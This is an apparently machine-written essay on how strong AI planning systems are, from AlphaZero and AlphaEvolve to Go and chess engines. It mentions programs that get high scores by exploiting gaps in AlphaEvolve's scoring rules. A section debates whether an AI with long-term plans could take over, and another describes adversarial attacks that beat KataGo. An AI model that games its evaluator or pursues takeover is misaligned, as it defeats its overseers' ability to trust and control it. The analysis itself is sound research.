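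AlphaTensor, released in 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications by playing a game with a three-dimensional table of numbers. The table records which products of entries from the two matrices contribute to each entry of the answer. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication. If the table reaches all zeros, the moves form a correct algorithm with as many multiplications as moves. AlphaTensor's main result was a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

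This game has too many possible moves to consider them all, so AlphaTensor's search considers only a sample that its network suggests. A poor suggestion wastes time but can't produce a wrong algorithm, because a sequence of moves counts as an algorithm only if it reduces the table to zero. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026), which uses a learning system to find a formula for another sorting method, describes the same division of work in AlphaGo, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev: "the model may be uncertain, while execution and mathematics remain exact".

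In each of these systems, people supplied an exact simulator. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns its own. As Mankowitz and colleagues explain, it divides the work among three networks:

1. The first turns the current situation into a list of numbers.
2. The second takes such a list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward.
3. The third takes any list and suggests good actions and estimates the total reward to come.

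MuZero's search tree is made of lists of numbers instead of board positions. Training only requires these lists to be good enough to predict rewards, values and good actions, so they can leave out parts of the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without using the rules inside its search. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games without being given a simulator for them.

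MuZero learns a simulator, which extends the method to domains whose rules nobody can write down, provided that the system can practise there. It still had to play an enormous number of games, and in board games it received a list of the legal moves in each position. A learned simulator can be wrong about situations that were rare in training, as in Sutton and Barto's maze, where the learned models lacked the shortcut. DeepMind also used MuZero in the AlphaDev variant for six to eight items, mainly because predicting an instruction's effect was faster than running the program.

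AlphaProof (2024) searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The situation is a list of statements that still need proof, and a move is a line of Lean code. Lean either rejects the line or calculates what remains to be proved, so it serves as both simulator and evaluator. Some steps split a proof into several cases, all of which must be proved. The search method had to change to handle these splits, because in chess a player needs only one good move each turn.

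At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the one that the fewest contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and together the two systems scored at silver-medal level. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some proofs took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

DeepMind has since moved on to research problems. According to a Chinese news report, 齐鲁壹点's *AI又双叒攻克数学了？* (2026), a newer framework called AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 other open conjectures. It too searches for proofs by itself and uses a program to check the reasoning.

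### What carries over

The table compares each system with AlphaZero.

| System | Search | Network design | Simulator | Objective | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Monte Carlo tree search | Layers suited to a board | The rules of the game | Win the game | New for each game |
| MuZero | Kept | Partly kept, with an added part that predicts what follows an action | Replaced by a learned model | Kept for board games, replaced by points in Atari games | New for each game |
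| AlphaTensor | Kept, with a sample of the possible moves | Replaced | Replaced by exact arithmetic | Replaced by the fewest multiplications | New |
| AlphaDev | Kept | Replaced by networks that read code and registers | Replaced by running the program | Replaced by a correct, fast program | New for each task |
| AlphaProof | Kept, but adapted to proofs that split into cases | Replaced by a language model | Replaced by Lean | Replaced by a complete proof | Started from training on code and mathematics, then trained further |

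The search procedure and the idea of training a network on the results of its own searches carried over every time, but the trained skill mostly did not. None of these systems used anything that AlphaZero's networks had learned about chess or Go, and it is hard to see how that knowledge would have helped. AlphaProof is a partial exception, because its network started with what a language model had learned from a large amount of code and mathematics.

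These successes fit the scope reading's prediction that the same method becomes strong in a new domain once somebody supplies the parts. But supplying the parts can take a lot of work. Researchers had to choose the problems, think of matrix multiplication as a game with a table of numbers, decide which instructions AlphaDev could use, and prove a theorem so that they could check longer sorting routines. In all five systems, scoring a result took little computation and was almost error-free, so the table gives little evidence about domains where success is hard to measure.

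### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve reduces this work by using a general model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced it as a coding agent based on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explain the procedure:

1. A person describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program, which can be very simple, and an evaluator that scores programs.
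2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and includes them in a prompt.
3. Language models read the prompt and write modified versions.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs join the collection, and the process repeats from step 2.

AlphaEvolve keeps several separate groups of programs, or the best program of each type (the best short one and the best long one, for example). If it kept only the highest scorers, the collection could soon fill up with near-copies of one program. Keeping a variety means a weaker program with an unusual idea can stay in the collection long enough for the models to improve it.

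AlphaEvolve searches but doesn't plan in the sense used so far, because it scores whole programs and doesn't predict where a sequence of edits will lead. AlphaDev kept AlphaZero's tree search and learned each task from scratch, whereas AlphaEvolve drops the tree search but uses the same trained language models for every task. Those models can already write code in many languages, so nobody has to define a list of moves or train a new network for each task.

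One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method needs 49. AlphaTensor, which was built specifically for this kind of problem, had improved on 49 only in binary arithmetic. Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to its computers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

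*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Other researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how close fast algorithms can get to the best answer on some problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

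The approach doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that can use models anyone can download. The system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The comparison is rough because AlphaEvolve may have used a different amount of computation.

All Google Cloud customers can now use AlphaEvolve on their own code, according to *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线，提供"进化式代码优化即服务"* (钟, July 2026). They select the code to improve and set limits on running time or memory, and AlphaEvolve returns a result within hours. The price depends on the size of the task and the length of the search.

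*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes a related approach, in which teams of AI agents improved quantum computing algorithms that model fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that an algorithm is correct. It is especially useful here because today's quantum computers are too limited to test many such algorithms by running them.

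People still have to decide what counts as a good result, and this can be the slowest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months refining their instructions and scoring rules, because they often discovered what they had left out only after seeing AlphaEvolve's solutions. A program can also get a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring rules, so the experts had to keep checking whether the best-scoring solutions were valid.

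## Does a narrow domain make planning stronger or weaker?

A narrow domain can make a planner stronger than it would be anywhere else, for example by making its goal easier to specify. The rules of chess define a win, so the designers of a chess engine don't have to choose a goal, whereas AlphaEvolve's users spent months working out what they wanted it to score. But a narrow domain may leave a strong planner little to achieve, and a system that has learned nothing else may lack knowledge that would help it plan.

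### What a narrow domain gives a planner

An exact simulator helps more the further ahead a planner looks, because a learned model's errors build up. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a 40-step line entirely right 67% of the time, but a 200-step line only 13% of the time. A chess engine can compute positions exactly from the rules at any depth, so it goes wrong only when it scores a position badly or skips a line that mattered.

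Narrow domains also make practice easier. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, consider a system that gets a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions. If each action may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the length of the sequence. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, about 35% of attempts get through 10 steps, but only about 1 in 38,000 gets through 100. Barak and Edelman suggest that AlphaZero succeeded partly because chess allows few moves at each turn, and partly because a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. A company can't undo the launch of a bad product in the same way. Self-play helps too, since every game produces a result and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

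A narrow system can also use all its training compute on one task. AlphaZero used about 45,000 chip-hours to learn chess alone, whereas chess is a tiny part of what a general model learns.

### Ceilings and solved games

No planner can do better than the best outcome in its domain. If the domain has n equally weighted outcomes, the share at least as good as the best one is 1/n. A planner that reaches the best outcome therefore has an optimization power of −log₂(1/n) = log₂(n) bits, which more computation can't increase.

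Noughts and crosses has three results, so the ceiling on optimization is log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, if they have equal weight. If they are weighted by how often they occur in random play, the ceiling for the first player is about 0.8 bits, because that player wins 58.5% of random games. The game is a draw when both sides play perfectly, so against an opponent who plays perfectly, a supercomputer can do no better than the draw a careful child can guarantee.

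Checkers is far larger, with about 5 × 10^20 positions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that it is also a draw with perfect play. They worked backwards to build a table of results for every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until enough lines of play reached the table to prove the draw. The project took 18 years, although the best result a player can force is the same as in noughts and crosses. A ceiling in bits limits how much a planner can achieve, but it doesn't measure how hard the ceiling is to reach.

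Nobody has solved chess as a whole, but similar tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Some wins in these tables take more than 500 moves, far more than any grandmaster could work out. An engine with the tables plays these endings perfectly by looking up each move, so a better search or evaluator would not improve its play in them.

Engines may also be near the limit of how well chess can be played from the normal starting position. Stockfish drew three quarters of its games on the CCRL blitz list, and organisers of engine tournaments often choose openings that favour one side to avoid even more draws. Frequent draws hide differences in planning. By the Elo formula, an engine that wins one game in 20 and draws the rest is only about 17 points ahead, however much more deeply it searches. But frequent draws don't prove that both engines are nearly perfect, because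 two engines with the same blind spots would also draw often.

A narrow domain can still allow strong optimization if it contains many possible outcomes. DeepMind's researchers counted roughly 10^32 programs that might sort three items in fewer instructions than AlphaDev's, and picking the single best one would amount to about 106 bits of optimization. But there is a limit, and Ullrich and Hack's proof shows that AlphaDev had already reached it for sorting four items with the instructions it was given.

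### How well do general models play chess?

The best general models are much weaker at chess than narrow engines, which suggests that planning strength does not come mainly from broad knowledge.

On the public leaderboard chessbenchllm, language models play one another and a few engines with known Lichess ratings. A model receives the position and the earlier moves as text, and replies with a move. After an illegal move it gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The table shows some ratings from mid-November 2026. "Medium" and "high" refer to how much a model reasons before it moves.

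| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |

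The best general models have ratings of about 2,000 to 2,250, very roughly the level of a strong club player. With so few games, the order at the top is uncertain. The ratings may also be too high. Eubos, an engine with a fixed rating of 2357, had won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, while a model rated 2,000 should score about one point in every nine games against it. However, Eubos may have played mostly weaker models. According to chessbenchllm, the models would probably also do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

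General models have improved quickly at chess. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, July 2026) found that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players, and that some lost to an opponent that moved at random. About 20 entries on the November leaderboard are rated above Maia-1100. But chess skill does not closely follow general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is three years old and far less capable overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its estimated chess rating is slightly higher.

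Subtracting these ratings from Stockfish's would be a mistake, because Stockfish's comes from games against other engines. Even two scales tied to Lichess can differ widely. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's rating at 2071, nearly 500 points above its rating on the leaderboard.

Their tests allow a direct comparison because they also included versions of Stockfish with very little search. When Stockfish examined 100 positions per move, its rating was 2085, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,000 positions, which it can normally examine in a tiny fraction of a second, its rating was 2597, about 400 points above the best general model they tested.

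The comparison is also unequal because general models have had far less practice at chess and have to keep track of the board without an exact simulator. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, attributes their play to pattern recognition and a kind of intuition that narrows down the moves worth considering, much as it does for people. The ratings therefore show that breadth can't replace specialised training and search at chess, though breadth might still help a system that had both.

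### QUEEN, a chess network joined to a language model

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced QUEEN, which combines broad and specialised training. It connects a Leela chess network with 240 million parameters, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, to SmolLM3, a small general language model with 3 billion parameters and little knowledge of chess. Extra layers give the language model access to the chess network's activations as it generates text.

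The researchers first trained these connecting layers on questions whose answers a program could check. The first questions covered where the pieces stand, and later ones covered which moves are legal and what the board will look like up to eight moves later. Next, about 8,600 example explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol taught the model to recommend a move, give the expected line of play and explain both. After this training, the model's rating was 1782.

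Seven more rounds of training followed, using AlphaZero's idea of learning from the results of a search, but with written analysis in place of numbers:

1. The model suggests three moves. If they are all bad, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst one.
2. The model analyses the position after each move. If an analysis contains a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position.
3. Another language model combines the three analyses into an explanation of the original position.
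4. If the new explanation contains a better line of play than the model's first attempt, it becomes a training example.

QUEEN's final rating was 2697, slightly below the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating was 2201. Both test ratings are based on only 32 games each, and QUEEN's rating fell by 105 points in one of the seven rounds, so small differences mean little.

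To see what the chess network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues trained an early version of their model without it and described the board in words instead. This version was rated 514, compared with 1782 with the network. They gave the same 514 rating to a model that lost all 32 of its games. In tactical puzzles, the version without the network avoided a mistake on the first move 9.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% with it. They did not repeat the test on the finished model, so we don't know how much of its 2697 rating depends on the chess network.

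The general models seem to have added little playing strength. QUEEN remained weaker than its own chess network playing alone, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of putting that network's knowledge into words. When they replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's examples with explanations generated from Stockfish's old handmade evaluation, the resulting model started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the main version at the same stage. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the chess network 54% of the time, so it does not simply copy the network.

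The language model contributed the explanations, which were less reliable than the moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and gave its own explanations 3.61.

### What general models do better

The general models that play mediocre chess are much stronger in some larger domains. The newest Claude model on the chess leaderboard has a rating of only 1867. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general model. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

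The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
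- The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written programs accept every step of the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

The proof is good evidence that broad knowledge can strengthen planning. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A system that knew only one area of number theory would probably not have found it. Even AlphaProof, built specifically to search for proofs, started from a language model.

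But Alpöge supplied part of the plan by guiding Claude through months of repeated attempts, so the proof doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone. In an article that Torres summarises, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasts this with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. General models can therefore find new mathematics with very little guidance, but these cases don't show that they can yet find a proof on this scale that way.

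Software is a second case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

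The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours.

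Everyday work seems harder than METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared time horizons at 80% reliability. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also did worse on METR's own tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

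Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

This pattern suggests that a reliable evaluator matters more than narrowness. Programming and mathematics cover a very wide range of problems, but test suites and proof checkers let a model practise them much as AlphaZero practised chess. Narrow domains usually have reliable evaluators, which may be why engines became superhuman at board games decades before general models proved famous theorems.

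### Planning in an unpredictable world

If planning strength depends on practice and reliable scoring, it may be much lower where neither is available. Barak and Edelman made a similar argument about AI takeover when GPT-3 was still a leading language model. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that it would gain much from strategies that take years to work, which they call "3-dimensional chess".

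Some researchers distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, and an AI system can learn from many such tests, but nobody can confidently judge a company's ten-year strategy until the company has followed it. Over long periods, small events and many other people's decisions also make results unpredictable. In weather forecasting, for example, a sophisticated model is much better than a simple one at predicting the next few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither does better than the seasonal average.

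Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive. They compare a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and see no reason why the all-AI firm would dominate. They think the same applies to a takeover, because an AI system with long-term plans would have to defeat people who have powerful short-term AI.

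Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman argue that chief executives should have the higher scores if processing information quickly were the key to long-term decisions. But medical schools, unlike company boards, select directly for academic ability, which could explain the gap. The scores also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

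One reader replied that an AI system would need only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Another rejected the distinction between short-term engineers and long-term executives, because many executives care mostly about the next quarter and scientists also follow long programmes. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

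A planner can also pursue a distant goal without planning far ahead. It can look one month ahead, act, see what happened and plan again. If it gains 2% on its rivals every month and the gains compound, it will be about 11 times ahead after ten years without making a ten-year forecast. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with short-term AI would make the same monthly gains. That seems right if people can use the AI's advice without slowing it down much and the AI is trustworthy.

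Later events are mixed evidence for Barak and Edelman's argument. They wrote that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but it has since driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics. On the other hand, the weak results on METR's judgement tasks are what one would expect from their argument, and the Riemann proof came from a human strategist working with a powerful assistant.

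### Superhuman is not omnipotent

Another argument for limits on superintelligence comes from chess. AlphaZero lost 6 of its 1,000 games in the main match against Stockfish. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. Even a large advantage in skill might not make up for a bad start. On one estimate, a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points, so playing without a queen would lower an engine's effective rating by about 2,000. An engine rated 3,500 would then play like someone rated 1,500 and should lose to a grandmaster. Similarly, a superintelligent system would still need energy and materials to run factories.

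The calculation about the queen is unreliable because it assumes that a pawn is worth the same at every level of play and that the losses add up. The general conclusion is surely true, but it rules out very little, because a system doesn't have to be omnipotent to defeat people. No human player would expect to beat AlphaZero from an equal start. Chess also fixes what each side starts with, whereas a planner outside chess may be able to gather money, allies or information before a contest begins.

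Chess may also be too small to show how much planning can achieve. Unlimited intelligence gives no advantage over a careful child in noughts and crosses, but it gives a decisive advantage in chess, mostly through ideas that experts already knew. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and AI programs overturned more of what Go professionals believed. For example, they made it normal to invade a corner very early in the game, which most professionals had considered a mistake. If this trend continues, a strong planner's advantage in the wider world could be larger and harder to understand than its advantage in chess. But three games are weak evidence of a trend, and all of them lack the unpredictability that Barak and Edelman emphasise.

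The Riemann proof fits both views. It builds on number theory that people already knew, much as AlphaZero's play builds on familiar principles. But Torres reports that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

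## How reliable is superhuman play in unusual positions?

Chess and Go engines learn mainly from positions that strong players reach, and their ratings come from ordinary games. Good results in those games don't guarantee good judgement in positions that strong players avoid. An opponent who knows which positions an engine misjudges can steer the game toward them. In Go, a program that loses to beginners has beaten one stronger than any professional this way.

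### An attack on KataGo

KataGo, first published in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learns from self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker practised against fixed copies of KataGo instead of against itself, starting with early, weak versions. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

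The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost every game. They trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it exploited a different weakness.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a few stones that look lost and lets KataGo surround them with a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In this simplified example, X is KataGo, O is the attacker and the star is an empty point.

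```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O * X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The star is the only empty point next to the ring. If the attacker plays there, it captures all 16 stones. If KataGo plays there, it captures the eight stones inside, and the ring has enough room to survive. Rings in real games are larger, and KataGo has to act several moves earlier. In one game, until move 189, it could still have saved its ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

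| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. It ranked as a novice on a public server and lost to one of the researchers, who is also a novice.

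More search helps KataGo. Researchers tested it on ten positions in which it had its last chance to win. It chose a wrong move in all ten with 1,600 simulations, but a right one in eight with 500,000. However, an attacker trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to play out, with an average of 8.4 moves between the last chance and the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million simulations, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

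The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a professional almost unbeatable. Other people have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

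### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge ring-shaped groups because these are very rare in normal games. To give it practice, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with such rings from December 2022. Later versions defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers.

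For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can directly combine information from any parts of the board.

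| Defence | Type of new attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
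| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. All the other attacks used rings of stones. The rings varied in size and shape, and the stones inside them varied too, but a person could defend against every version in much the same way. Training KataGo on some rings did not reliably prepare it for others.

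The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender used 4,096 simulations. The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the root cause. The transformer program lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore positions that it misjudges.

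They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Training against a much larger collection of attacks might therefore work, if someone can find a way to produce them with less computation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, it is stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and handles rings better, but is still vulnerable.

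### Fortresses and long puzzles in chess

In chess, a fortress is a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely because the stronger side has no way to break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra rooks but can't do anything useful with them, while Black safely moves the king back and forth. A person can see that this won't change. Stockfish searches ahead, finds White's extra pieces still on the board at the end of every line, and scores the position as winning. Searching five moves further gives the same score. The engine scores the position as a draw only when its search reaches the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

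Fortresses also occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes one that Leela Chess Zero built against Stockfish from a lost position. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated itself as seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves, and a score that high normally means a win more than 99% of the time. A network from the Leela project gave a draw a probability of 76%, and gave 93% to the only move that kept the draw. According to the forum post, Leela does no better than Stockfish on fortresses, so the result probably depends on the position and the version of the network.

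Composers have built fortresses to confuse engines. In one, from ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, White is far behind and has to give up a bishop as well. White then pushes five pawns until they lock the whole board, which draws the game. People can find this idea, but an engine playing White loses.

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues measured how much extra search helps with such positions. They collected 53 fortresses and similar puzzles and compared them with 200 other puzzles that chess enthusiasts had found to be hard for engines.

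| Engine and search per position | Fortresses and similar puzzles solved | Other hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 1 million simulations | 41% | 32% |
| AlphaZero, 100 million simulations | 45% | 66% |
| Stockfish 15, 2 minutes | 42% | 80% |
| Stockfish 15, 20 minutes | 57% | 88% |

A hundred times as much search doubled AlphaZero's success on the ordinary hard puzzles but added only four percentage points on the fortresses. Practice helped much more. A version of AlphaZero with less training solved just 4% of the fortress set, but it solved 96% when the researchers let it start half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. It also solved 15 of 17 variations that they had held back. But when they trained it on one family of positions and tested it on another, it solved only 2 of 17. So AlphaZero can learn to judge fortresses, but what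 it learns about one kind helps little with another.

The researchers also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to play differently from one another. With 100 million simulations, the team solved 55% of the fortress set, counting a position as solved if at least one member solved it, compared with 45% for ordinary AlphaZero. This fits the suspicion that practising against a single style of play leaves gaps.

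Engines can also miss a win that their search can reach. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Stockfish 14 and Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, which several grandmasters failed to solve at a tournament in 1987. White wins by a long series of forcing moves that includes a knight sacrifice. At a depth of 30, counting both players' moves, Stockfish rated Black almost three pawns ahead and did not rank the winning first move among its top five. It found the move at a depth of 39, after 18 minutes.

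Stockfish's reported depth is misleading here. The sacrifice looks bad at first, so the engine probably put it late in the move order and searched it less deeply. Leela failed on a corrected version of the puzzle even after searching 60 million positions. It spent 92.5% of them on a capture that its network preferred and only 7.4% on the winning move. A learned bias against sacrifices may have contributed. Once the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. Much more search can solve a puzzle like this, unlike most fortresses, but an engine that searches only a few moves deeper may still spend that search on the wrong lines.

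### Winning without a queen

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. An ordinary engine is poorly suited to this because it assumes that its opponent will find the best replies. With a queen missing, every move loses against such an opponent, so the engine's search does little to favor the move that is hardest for a person to answer. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the engine Leela played much better at odds with a "contempt" setting, which in effect assumes a weaker opponent. Networks trained for particular odds were much stronger still.

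*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. The resulting network played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

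In blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, Leela can give up even more. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a blitz match 9.5 to 4.5 despite having an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Of the several grandmasters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

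Leela's results when it starts without a queen imply a rating far above the earlier estimate of 1,500. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports that a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even when Leela had White, and 2607 when it had Black. Lichess ratings are nearly 300 points higher than official blitz ratings at this level, but that still puts Leela at least 800 points above the estimate. But these were blitz games, and Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute people have to think.

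### Average and worst-case strength

An engine's average strength is its expected score against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is its score against whichever opponent does best against it:

average score = Σ (share of games against an opponent × score against that opponent)

worst-case score = the lowest score against any possible opponent

Suppose an engine scores 99% against ordinary opponents, but one opponent in 1,000 uses an attack that holds it to 3%. Its average score falls only to 98.9%, while its worst-case score is 3% or lower.

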